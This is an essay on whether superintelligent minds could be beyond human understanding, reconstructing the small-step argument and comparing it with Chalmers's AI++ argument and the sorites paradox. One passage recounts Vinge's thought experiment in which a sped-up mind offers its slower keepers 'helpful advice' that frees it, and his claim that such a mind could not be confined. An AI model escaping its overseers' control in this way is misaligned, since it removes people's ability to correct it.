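# Minds Beyond Human Understanding and the Argument from Small Steps

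## What it means for a mind to be beyond our understanding

An incomprehensible mind is one whose reasoning or concepts humans could not grasp. Whether such minds could exist is debated in the philosophy of mind and in discussions of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. One argument that they could exist is the small-step argument. A mind slightly more intelligent than ours seems possible, and so does a mind slightly more intelligent than that one. Nothing obvious stops the series, and after enough steps it seems to reach minds that compare to ours roughly as ours compare to a goldfish's.

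People come to the question with different worries. Someone who expects machines to overtake humans wants to know whether people could still check the machines' work or plan for their arrival. A philosopher may care more about the human side of the comparison and ask whether human thought has a limit at all. The novelist who did most to spread the idea first worried that he could no longer write plausible stories set in the far future.

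### Good, Vinge and the goldfish

The modern discussion goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than we can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

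That is a claim about ability, and it does not imply that people would fail to understand the machine. Good even allowed that the machine might be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, and its instructions would be of little use if we could not understand them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, added the claim about understanding. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, in its entry *Singularity*, traces this sense of the term to a short piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote there that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding" when we did. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, uses "singularity" for the point at which entities of greater than human intelligence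 start to drive progress and our old models stop working. Vinge reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that their best efforts now ended in "the unknowable". By 1995 he had gone further, calling things beyond that point "completely unknowable" in an interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions.

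Vinge uses animal comparisons to make two different points. In his 1993 essay, he argues that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, which is a point about power. A later comparison, which the futurist Max More quotes in an obituary, is about understanding (More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*). Vinge thought that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, you could explain to him in a day or two how everything works, but a goldfish would stay "permanently clueless". Past technical change put people in Twain's position, while the singularity, in Vinge's view, would put them in the goldfish's.

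The comparison is good because it separates a lack of information from a lack of capacity. Twain has only missed some news, while the goldfish would be no better off if it heard all of it. As an argument, though, the comparison assumes the point in dispute, which is that the gap between us and a superhuman mind would resemble the gap between fish and humans rather than the gap between 1900 and 1997. Someone who thinks that humans crossed an important line when they acquired language and abstract thought will say that we would lack only information, as Twain does, however far ahead the other mind may be.

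Vinge faced roughly that objection in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson, impatient with loose talk about the singularity, organised a written debate on it. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument on an email list followed. Vinge was somewhat surprised that the commentators objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, because in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine of even human intelligence. Hanson argued, in Vinge's summary, that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this.

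Vinge now put the claim more carefully, writing that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This claim is much weaker because it replaces the absolute "unknowable" with a matter of degree, and because it concerns the progress such minds would make rather than the minds themselves.

Hanson (1998), in a post titled *Singularity*, took this to mean that Vinge did not literally believe in an unknowable future. He agreed that more advanced technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from ours, and shifted the debate to how soon all this would happen.

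Hanson may have declared the matter closed too early. Vinge called the mild form of his claim "very credible", but in the same set of replies he said that his intuition still favoured the strong form. He had not changed his mind ten years later, in a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published after Vinge's death in a post also titled *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge placed himself nearer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the singularity, and he used the goldfish comparison again. He was therefore ready to defend the mild claim, and he also believed the strong one without being able to prove it.

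### Five ways to fail to understand a mind

Part of the trouble is the word "understand". Faced with another mind, we might be unable to do any of these things:

1. predict its behaviour;
2. know its goals;
3. follow its reasoning, that is, see how each step supports the next;
4. grasp the concepts in which it reasons;
5. imagine its experience, or what it is like to be that mind.

Vinge's remarks touch on nearly all of these ways a mind can be beyond our understanding. The opaque wall is a failure of prediction, because novelists could not predict what the world as a whole would be like once such minds had changed it. The goldfish is an example of lacking the concepts. In the interview that More quotes, Vinge also said that he had tried in his stories to imagine emotions that superhumans have and humans do not, which is a matter of experience. These failures do not always occur together.

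Take a chess engine that plays far better than any human being. Its goal is no secret: it plays for checkmate. Its next move is another matter, since a player who could reliably predict the engine's moves could play as well as the engine does. The same player can still predict, with great confidence, who will win. Knowledge of goals, then, can survive a complete failure to foresee behaviour in detail, and it supports forecasts of a coarser kind. (How far such forecasts reach when the mind is much stranger than a chess engine is a large question of its own.)

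We may also fail to understand a mind's goals, even when we can follow its reasoning. A hired advocate may present a case that any juror can follow from beginning to end, yet the juror will learn nothing about what the advocate privately wants. This doesn't depend on the advocate being more intelligent than the juror.

Reasoning and concepts are harder to separate, but a person can grasp either without the other. Multiplying one thousand-digit number by another requires no concept that a schoolchild lacks, yet nobody can keep the whole calculation in mind at once. Conversely, a student can confirm that every line of a formal proof obeys the rules of logic without knowing what the theorem is about. The student has followed the reasoning, in a limited sense, without the concepts. It matters a great deal which of these positions we would be in when faced with a superior mind. We can work through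 a long calculation with paper and patience, but it is much less clear how we could gain a concept we lack.

Knowing what a mind's experiences are like is also different from understanding its reasoning. A person blind from birth can master optics and the physiology of the eye and still not know what red looks like. The same person can follow a sighted neighbour's reasoning perfectly well, and the neighbour need not be the more intelligent of the two.

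Failing to predict something also doesn't show that we can't comprehend it. Nobody can predict the roll of a die, but physics has all the concepts needed to explain how a die behaves. Vinge moves from the writers' wall, an example of the most common failure on the list, to the goldfish, an example of one of the deepest. A failure to predict is weak evidence of an inability to comprehend.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that he found a "level-headed view" increasingly plausible, on which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than a human intellect. Such a creature would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It would correlate vast amounts of information beneath its awareness, and its self-aware part would make decisions using whatever surfaced. We could presumably follow those decisions. We might know the creature's goals and even have some idea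 of what it is like to be one, since we too rely on processes in ourselves that we cannot inspect. But we could not trace how it arrived at its hunches. Whether the creature is incomprehensible therefore depends on which item on the list one means.

### In practice and in principle

Each of the five failures has a mild and a severe form. We fail in practice when we lack enough time, memory, teaching or patience, and in principle when no amount of these would help. Twain's ignorance of 1997 is a failure in practice that Vinge estimates would take a day or two to fix, while the goldfish's failure is one in principle.

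To say that a mind is beyond our understanding "in principle", we have to specify what may change and what must stay fixed. If we may alter the brain itself, then perhaps no mind is closed to us, because we could turn ourselves into minds of that kind. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge much the same thing when they met in 1982. As Vinge recalled it to Orban, Moravec agreed with all of the forecast except the word "singularity", because the transition would be smooth for those who took part in it, and he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge conceded that his claim about unintelligibility might be moot if we become smarter along the way. Even if it were moot in practice, it would still be true that human beings as they now are could not understand the later minds without first becoming something else. The claim therefore has content only if our kind of mind stays fixed, while time, teaching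 and written records may grow without limit.

Whether a mind is beyond our understanding also depends on who "we" are. If "we" meant a single unaided person with little time, incomprehensible minds would already be common, since most people could not follow a research paper in algebraic geometry in an afternoon. A person with a library and a computer can understand more, so a mind would have to be harder to follow to count as incomprehensible. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a human with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Many such people working together can do things that none of them understands alone. For example, every part of a modern processor is understood by some engineer, though no single engineer understands all of them.

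Working in groups and using tools help people most when something is hard to understand because of its size, since they can divide it among themselves. Groups and tools would help less, or not at all, with an idea that no member of the group can form. A thousand goldfish are no closer to understanding 1997 than one goldfish is. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether our tools put us in a better position than the goldfish.

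### A faster mind and a better one

A mind can surpass ours by thinking the same kind of thoughts faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", or by thinking thoughts of another kind, which he called "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the weak form, he imagines a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds on the masters' clock, and one of the masters' days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years.

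The masters could not keep up. Yet the prisoner is an ordinary human being, and every thought in those 2,700 years is one a human can have. If the masters think as humans do, anyone with 2,700 years could read a full diary page by page. So if a mind differs from ours only in speed, we could follow it in principle but not in practice. Such a mind may still be extremely dangerous, and Vinge was arguing that nobody could keep it confined.

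Vinge explains the strong form with the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. He asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight, and he clearly expects the answer to be no. He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. This fits the rule about what must stay fixed, since a rewired dog has a different kind of mind. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. His best suggestion is that such beings would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, so that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

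The dog example is a convincing argument that more speed does not always bring more insight. It is a weaker argument about understanding, because the dog has no teacher, and learning an idea is much easier than discovering it. Most people would not discover calculus in a thousand years of trying, but many learn it in a year from a teacher. The goldfish has Vinge as a teacher, but only for a day or two. To show that a creature cannot grasp a concept even in principle, one would have to see it fail despite an excellent teacher and unlimited time. Goldfish and dogs very probably would fail. Nobody has run this test on humans, and we cannot draw conclusions about ourselves from the two animals unless we already know that we resemble them in the relevant way.

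### The sense that the small-step argument needs

Most of these meanings are of no use to the small-step argument. If "beyond our understanding" meant that we cannot predict the mind's moves, a chess engine would already qualify, and the argument would not need a long series of ever more intelligent minds. A mind can also have hidden goals, or experiences we cannot imagine, without being more intelligent than we are, as the examples of the advocate and the sighted neighbour show. And if it were enough that we fail to understand a mind in practice, a sped-up human mind would qualify, even though its thoughts would be the same.

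On the remaining, strong reading, somewhere above us in the series there would be minds whose reasoning or concepts people with brains like ours could not understand, even in principle. This would be true even if all of us worked together, with our books and computers and as much time and teaching as we liked. The philosopher Colin McGinn's term "cognitive closure" covers the part about concepts. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory.

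On the strong reading, a mind beyond our understanding could have a thought that no human could ever be taught. This reading makes the conclusion interesting but also harder to establish. It is easy to agree that we could not keep pace with a much more intelligent mind or guess its next move, but agreeing to that does not commit anyone to the strong reading.

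## The argument from small steps, premise by premise

The small-step argument has no standard printed version, so the one below is a reconstruction. Philosophers have supplied its parts over more than three centuries, but no one seems to have set it out in numbered premises or compared it in print with the sorites paradox, in which steps that are each too small to matter on their own lead from a clear truth to a clear falsehood.

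John Locke came close to the argument from small steps in 1689. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he finds no gaps between the species below us. Some fish have wings, some birds live in the water, and some animals seem to have as much reason as some people. Each species differs only a little from the next, down to lifeless matter. Locke thought it probable that species of spirits also rise above us "by gentle degrees". He expected more species above us than below because we are much further from God than from nothing, and he added that we have no clear ideas of these higher beings.

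Locke expects the ascent for a theological reason, whereas modern authors appeal to evolution and computers. They also hold that we cannot understand the higher minds because those minds are so far above us, while Locke's explanation is how we form our idea of a spirit. He says we reflect on our own minds and imagine the same operations in a higher degree. If so, we could not understand a spirit with an operation we lack, even if it stood only one step above us.

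### Four premises and a conclusion

1. Human minds exist.
2. From any mind in the chain, a slightly more intelligent mind is possible.
3. Such steps can add up to a total gain as large as we like.
4. A large enough gain puts a mind beyond our understanding.

Therefore, minds beyond our understanding are possible.

The chain is the imagined series of minds that starts with ours. "Possible" means the laws of nature allow such a mind, whether or not anyone ever builds it. "Beyond our understanding" has the strong sense that we could not understand such a mind even in principle.

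The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Nobody rejects the first. The third is stronger than necessary. Physics probably rules out unlimited intelligence, but the conclusion requires only that the steps reach a gain large enough to satisfy the fourth premise.

The third premise does not follow from the second. Suppose the first step adds 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. There is always a more intelligent mind, yet all the gains together come to about 21 per cent. The third premise follows only if the steps don't shrink too fast.

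### Why the steps seem possible

The everyday reason to accept the second premise is that people differ in intelligence, often by small amounts. But this supports only the steps within the human range, and the premise must also hold for the most intelligent person alive. Who that person is depends on who happens to have been born, so it would be odd if they were also exactly at the limit of what a mind can be.

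In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) makes a similar point about the species, arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why do people think humans are stupid*, goes further and argues that we are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation, because hominids very slightly less intelligent than us lived for millions of years and never built one. This is a good reason to doubt that we are as intelligent as a species can be, though it doesn't establish how much more intelligent a mind could be. The AI researcher Drew McDermott sees little reason to think that machines could go far beyond us, but Chalmers reports in *The Singularity: A Reply* that McDermott agrees the lowest level of intelligence that permits civilisation is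 unlikely to be the highest level possible.

The best evidence for the third premise is human evolution. Humans descend from small, mouse-like mammals, and each generation closely resembled its parents. Small steps have therefore already added up to a gap about as wide as the one between a mouse and a person, although the resemblance between parents and offspring doesn't settle whether intelligence rose evenly. Extending this chain beyond humans is a plausible extrapolation.

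*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) calls a scale of intelligence that runs from mouse to Einstein naively anthropocentric, and argues that it leads people to overestimate how hard a system will be to improve further. If anything, this objection supports the small-step argument.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* is less helpful to the argument, because it treats intelligence as nonlinear. On that view, a system can make foolish errors and still have outstanding general intelligence, and a brilliant IQ test score is weak evidence of ability at anything else. If there is no single scale, "slightly more intelligent" has no clear meaning. A defender could reply that one mind is a step above another if it is at least as good at everything and slightly better at something. This makes the second premise easy to accept, since a little extra memory with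 no loss elsewhere would be enough. But it makes the fourth harder to accept, because it isn't obvious that even a great many such additions would ever produce a thought we could not follow.

### Why a large gain might defeat understanding

The usual support for the fourth premise is the analogy that a far superior mind would be to us as we are to mice. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, ask which creature is a thousand times less intelligent than an average human, and suggest a lizard or perhaps an insect. They then ask how we could hope to grasp something a thousand times more intelligent than we are. They also warn that any attempt to quantify intelligence is highly misleading, which casts some doubt on their figure of a thousand. A reviewer of Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) in The New York Review of Books suggests that, just as a dog cannot understand calculus,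 we may be unable to grasp the concepts that a more advanced physics would require.

If the first premise is about an ancient mouse-like mammal instead of a human being, the argument's conclusion is true. Small steps led from that animal to minds whose reasoning it could never have followed. So nobody can dismiss the argument by claiming that small steps never add up to an important difference.

The mouse is a poor guide to why understanding fails. According to the fourth premise, it fails because the gap between the two minds is too large. But a mouse presumably can't follow its own littermate's reasoning, in the sense of seeing how one thought supports another, even though the gap between them is almost nil. It seems unable to think about reasoning at all, which humans can do.

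Nagel's own comparison avoids this problem. As Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel considers people who keep the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives and cannot conceive of some things that we can. Nagel then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to those people, and suggests that they might conceive of things that we cannot. Nine-year-olds talk, count, argue and understand one another, so they have already crossed whatever line separates humans from mice, yet some truths still seem closed to them. Edward objects that Nagel has only explained why his view is intuitive, and has not examined the reasons other philosophers give for rejecting it. The objection is fair, but Nagel's intuition is based on an actual case, which gives it more weight than a comparison with insects.

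Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, attributes to Nagel a milder view that is easy to confuse with this one. On that view, we might be unable to understand future conceptions of the world now because we would first have to work through a series of intermediate conceptions. Someone could hold this view and still expect us to understand them eventually. It describes Mark Twain's situation in 1997 better than the goldfish's.

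In another of Edward's examples, a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the other side could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child still can't follow, despite having every concept in the explanation, and tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler positions. If superior minds could have explanations that we can't follow in the same way, the fourth premise could be true even if we could grasp every concept. But Edward stipulates that the child will never understand, which is hard to believe of a real child with a pencil, a patient teacher and unlimited time. Four moves branch into many lines of play, but the child could check each line separately.

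Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, looks for support in the theory of computation. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites proofs that simpler types of machine cannot recognise some languages that more complex types can. A finite automaton, for example, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it cannot check whether brackets balance in strings of arbitrary length. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack for storing symbols.

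These gaps are real and permanent, but they fit the small-step argument badly. Adding a state to the finite automaton lets it handle brackets nested a little deeper, but no finite number of added states lets it handle every depth, so small additions never cross this gap. It is also doubtful that such classes separate one mind from another. Chalmers points out that if human beings are ordinary computational systems, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, despite enormous differences in intelligence.

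### Why understanding every neighbour is not enough

A natural objection to the whole argument is that there is no obvious point at which understanding would fail. We could surely understand a mind only 1 per cent more intelligent than ours, that mind could understand the one above it, and so on.

Suppose that our level of intelligence is 1 and that each mind in the chain is 1 per cent more intelligent than the one before. Suppose also that a mind can understand any other mind up to 1.5 times its own level. The first mind above ours is at 1.01, the second at 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, and the *n*th at 1.01ⁿ. We can understand the 40th, at about 1.489, but not the 41st, at about 1.504. Yet every mind in the chain can easily understand the next, which is only 1.01 times its own level.

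A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "within walking distance of" is not, because each house on a long road can be within walking distance of the next while the last is too far to walk to from the first. "Can understand" need not be transitive either. In the example, we understand the first mind above ours. That mind has a reach of 1.5 × 1.01 = 1.515, so it understands the 41st mind, which we do not. Donald Davidson considered the same possibility for a chain of translators.

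So the fact that each mind would understand the next doesn't refute the small-step argument. The argument also doesn't rely on the tolerance premise of the sorites paradox, that one small step never makes a difference, because in this example the step from the 40th mind to the 41st does.

The example proves only that understanding every neighbour is compatible with failing to understand a distant mind. It gives no reason to think that a mind's reach is limited, because it assumes a limit of 1.5. If the gains kept halving, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, no mind in the chain would exceed about 1.21, and we could understand them all.

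The ratios are also artificial. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not 1.5 times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100, since the score only records how a person compares with others. But the point about transitivity doesn't depend on the ratios. It requires only that we can rank minds by intelligence and that each mind can understand others only up to some number of steps above it.

### Chalmers's argument from AI+ to AI++

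Chalmers uses a similar series of steps to argue for a different conclusion. He wants to show that superintelligent machines *will* exist unless something gets in the way, and their being beyond our understanding is no part of the claim. He defines three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
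- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

For the purposes of the argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and he doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence.

He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first development and decades for each of the others. All three claims hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

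Chalmers supports the first claim by arguing that we should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely, and that evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight. For the move to AI+, he relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but biological reproduction is not obviously so, since getting better at reproducing would not make our children geniuses.

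The argument gets from AI+ to AI++ by a series of steps. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be whoever or whatever created it. Call the difference in intelligence between them δ. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator, it should be better at designing intelligent machines, and so it can create AI₂, which exceeds it by at least δ. AI₂ can create AI₃ in the same way. If enough steps of size δ add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++, the series reaches AI++.

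McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because each step is at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but it remains open whether each machine could create a successor that far above itself. Chalmers also considers the worry that fixed additions might never amount to AI++, and suggests treating δ as a ratio. If each machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator and AI++ means 100 times the human level, 49 generations are enough. This still depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled one, so the measure has to match what we intuitively mean by "far more intelligent".

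His crucial assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

Chalmers can state the reasoning without the word "intelligence". Let G be any capacity that we can compare between systems, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest G that a system can give to something it creates. Suppose we can create a machine with δ times our own G, where δ is greater than 1. By the proportionality thesis, the machine's G′ is at least δ times ours. Our G′ is at least as high as the machine's G, since we created it. The machine can therefore create a successor with at least δ times its own G, and after *n* generations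 G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. Any other capacity H will grow too if a high enough G always brings a higher H.

The algebra is sound, but it would be equally sound in cases where nobody expects an explosion. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers that a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train still better teachers, who would do the same in turn. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better can make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. He thinks that designing machines may be different, because a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This single comparison within one species is weak support for an argument that spans 49 generations.

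Chalmers describes three structural obstacles: we may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, we may be unable to create anything more intelligent than ourselves, or the gains may diminish from one generation to the next. He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of these. A correlation obstacle would arise if growth in the relevant capacity, such as programming ability, did not improve the abilities we care about. Finally, disasters, shortages or a lack of motivation could keep systems from using the capacities they have. He considers motivation the most likely obstacle, since people might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might see that creating successors was against their interests. In his reply to 26 commentaries, he admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, and he regrets that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality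 thesis.

The small-step argument doesn't need that thesis. It requires only that each more intelligent mind be possible, whether or not the mind below could build it. Two of Chalmers's obstacles would still threaten the argument. One is an upper limit on intelligence, and the other is a correlation obstacle, if the capacity that grew didn't affect which concepts a mind can form.

However, Chalmers's conclusion doesn't establish the fourth premise. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and places it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. But such a being might have only human thoughts, like Vinge's sped-up prisoner.

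### Whether anyone will climb the chain

A person can accept the small-step argument without believing that someone will actually climb the chain. Some writers suggest routes other than machines that design machines. David Pearce, in *Biointelligence Explosion*, expects people to edit the genes of their descendants, with gains accumulating over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years into posthuman superintelligence. Hanson thinks that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce AI++ anyway. Chalmers answers that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and that a gain of 90 points in 300 years would reach AI+ at best.

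In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) doubts that intelligence will grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. He argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Even at a steady 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad says that his reasons do not make the hypothesis physically impossible. They are strong reasons to expect intelligence to grow slowly or stop growing early, but the small-step argument does not require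 growth to happen by any particular date.

Toby Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chalmers's definition of AI++ and argues that we will probably never create it. He argues that if we created one such mind, there would soon be many, and if they were conscious, their experience would vastly outweigh ours. He holds that we should reason as if our own experience were a random sample from all experience, past, present and future, weighted by the size of the minds that have it. In a future full of AI++, it would be a great coincidence to find ourselves with small human minds, so that future is unlikely. The argument depends on the sampling rule, which Pereira introduces himself. The rule only lowers the probability that such minds will ever be common and gives no reason to think they are impossible.

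### Where the main objections apply

The main objections to the small-step argument apply to different premises:

- *A threshold*, a point at which a small gain in resources brings a new kind of ability, counts against the second premise. If some ability comes only all at once, then at that point in the chain no *slightly* more intelligent mind is possible. The conclusion may survive, because the minds on the far side of a jump could be even harder for us to understand.
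- *A ceiling on intelligence* counts against the second premise if there is a most intelligent possible mind, and against the third if the gains shrink towards a limit. The height of the ceiling matters. With a reach of 1.5, a ceiling at 1.2 times our level would block the conclusion, but a ceiling at twice our level would not.
- *A ceiling on how much there is to understand* counts against the fourth premise. Davidmanheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, uses chess as an illustration: people can watch the games of the superhuman program AlphaZero and mostly see what it is doing, because the game itself is bounded. He leaves open whether the world at large is like that.
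- *Universality*, the claimed power of a general mind to understand whatever any mind can, given enough time and memory, also counts against the fourth premise. A post titled *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* has a blunt version of it, that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner given enough time. Someone who believes this can accept every step in the chain, however high it goes, and still deny that it ever reaches a mind we could not understand.

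## The sorites paradox and whether the argument repeats it

The objections above are about minds, but another objection is that nobody should trust an argument made of many tiny steps, whatever its subject. The sorites paradox has given philosophers a reason for this distrust since the fourth century BC.

### The paradox of the heap

The paradox gets its name from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, and Eubulides, a philosopher of the Megarian school, is usually credited with inventing it. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, since a single grain seems too little to make the difference. If two don't, three don't. After 999,999 such steps, we conclude that a million grains do not make a heap. We can also start from a million grains that do make a heap and take away one at a time, until we have to call a single grain a heap.

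According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument must meet at least three conditions. It needs a finite series of values on the dimension that determines whether the word applies, such as the number of grains for "heap". Neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first value and false of the last. The tolerance premise then takes us from one end of the series to the other.

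The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives this example. A one-day-old human being is a child. If a human being is a child at *n* days old, they are still a child at *n* + 1 days. Therefore a human being is a child at 36,500 days old (about a hundred years). The argument is valid by mathematical induction, and the first premise is certainly true. Since the conclusion is false, the step from *n* to *n* + 1 must be false. But in classical logic, if that step is false, there is an exact day that is the last day of a person's childhood, which is almost as hard to believe as a hundred-year-old child.

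The logician George Boolos pointed out that we have a direct reason to reject the step, and was puzzled that people overlook it. Anyone who accepts the step must also accept that if a one-day-old is a child, so is a 36,500-day-old, which nobody would agree to if asked outright. Perhaps people hear the step as a loose generalisation like "people have ten toes", which is true despite a few exceptions, but mathematical induction requires a step that has none.

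### The same argument about minds

We can build an argument of this form for the chain of minds:

1. We can understand mind 0, an ordinary human mind.
2. If we can understand mind *n*, we can understand mind *n* + 1, which is only slightly more intelligent.

Therefore, we can understand every mind in the chain.

The most obvious sorites argument about minds is that there could be no incomprehensible ones, which is the opposite of the small-step argument's conclusion. It holds that we could surely understand a mind a little more intelligent than ours, and then the next one, and the next. Someone who argues this way is reasoning like the person who adds grains one at a time and never gets a heap.

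The argument works just as well downwards. If we start with a mind far up the chain that we cannot understand, and assume that a slightly less intelligent one would be no easier to understand, we conclude, step by step, that we cannot understand mind 0, and so cannot understand one another.

Unlike the argument about heaps, the upward argument doesn't end in an *obvious* falsehood. Everybody knows that a million grains can make a heap, but whether the chain contains a mind we cannot understand is the point in dispute. A person who thinks that we could understand any mind can therefore accept the upward argument.

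For comparison, a person can check a one-line proof in an afternoon, and if they can check *n* lines in an afternoon, it seems they can also check *n* + 1. It would follow that they can check a billion lines in an afternoon, which is false, so this argument is a true sorites. But if they have unlimited time and paper, anyone who can check *n* lines can certainly check *n* + 1. The argument then correctly shows that they can check a proof of any finite length, because the step holds without exception.

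A long series of small steps is not a fallacy in itself. If "understand" means understand in practice, the upward argument about minds is a sorites, because there are certainly things we could not follow in the time we have. If it means understand in principle, the argument is sound unless our understanding has a limit somewhere in the chain, in which case it is again a sorites. We can't tell from the size of the steps whether there is such a limit.

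The argument may also fail the requirement that the series follow the deciding dimension. The number of grains more or less decides whether something is a heap, but intelligence may not decide whether we can understand a mind. An alien no more intelligent than we are might think in concepts that we lack. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) uses "intelligent" as an example of a word that leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. Two minds could therefore be close in overall intelligence but differ greatly in the quality that determines whether we can understand them.

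### What the theories of vagueness imply

Most philosophers who work on the paradox think the tolerance premise is false, or at least not completely true. A few accept the absurd conclusion instead, as Peter Unger did when he argued in 1979 that words such as "heap" apply to nothing. The parallel claim about minds would be that nobody understands any mind, which is hard to take seriously.

To compare the other theories, suppose the chain has 1,000 minds above ours, and that we clearly can understand the lowest and clearly cannot understand the highest.

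On the epistemic theory, vague words have sharp boundaries, but we cannot find out where they are. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held a view of this kind, and Timothy Williamson is one of its leading modern defenders. Sorensen (2001) accepts that there is a tallest short giraffe and that the Buddha became fat in one second. If this theory is right, one mind in the chain, perhaps number 612, is the last that we can understand.

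Williamson explains why we could never identify the last comprehensible mind. To know something, we must be right by more than luck. Suppose mind 612 is comprehensible and the almost identical mind 613 is not. If we believed that 612 was comprehensible, we would be right only by luck. So we can know that a mind is comprehensible only if the next one is too, which means we can't know this about the last comprehensible mind.

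The epistemic theory also explains why every step seems safe. If the boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 steps, the chance that it lies at a given step is one in a thousand on average. You can be 99.9 per cent confident that each step is safe and still be certain that one of them fails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness explains, we become inconsistent only when we round that small chance down to zero.

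Many philosophers find it hard to believe that our loose use of words could fix such an exact line. Williamson replies that the line depends on usage in ways too complicated to trace, much as the weather depends on tiny disturbances. In the case of minds, if the human brain has a fixed capacity for understanding, the line might be a fact about brains rather than words, and experiments might eventually locate it.

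Kit Fine's 1975 supervaluation theory traces the problem to our language. We have never settled exactly what "heap" means, and there are many acceptable ways to make it exact. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable ways of making "we can understand it" exact put the boundary anywhere between mind 400 and mind 600. Then it is true that we can understand mind 300, false that we can understand mind 700, and neither true nor false that we can understand mind 500. The tolerance premise is false, because every acceptable way of making the phrase exact puts a boundary somewhere, but it isn't true of any particular step that the boundary lies there.

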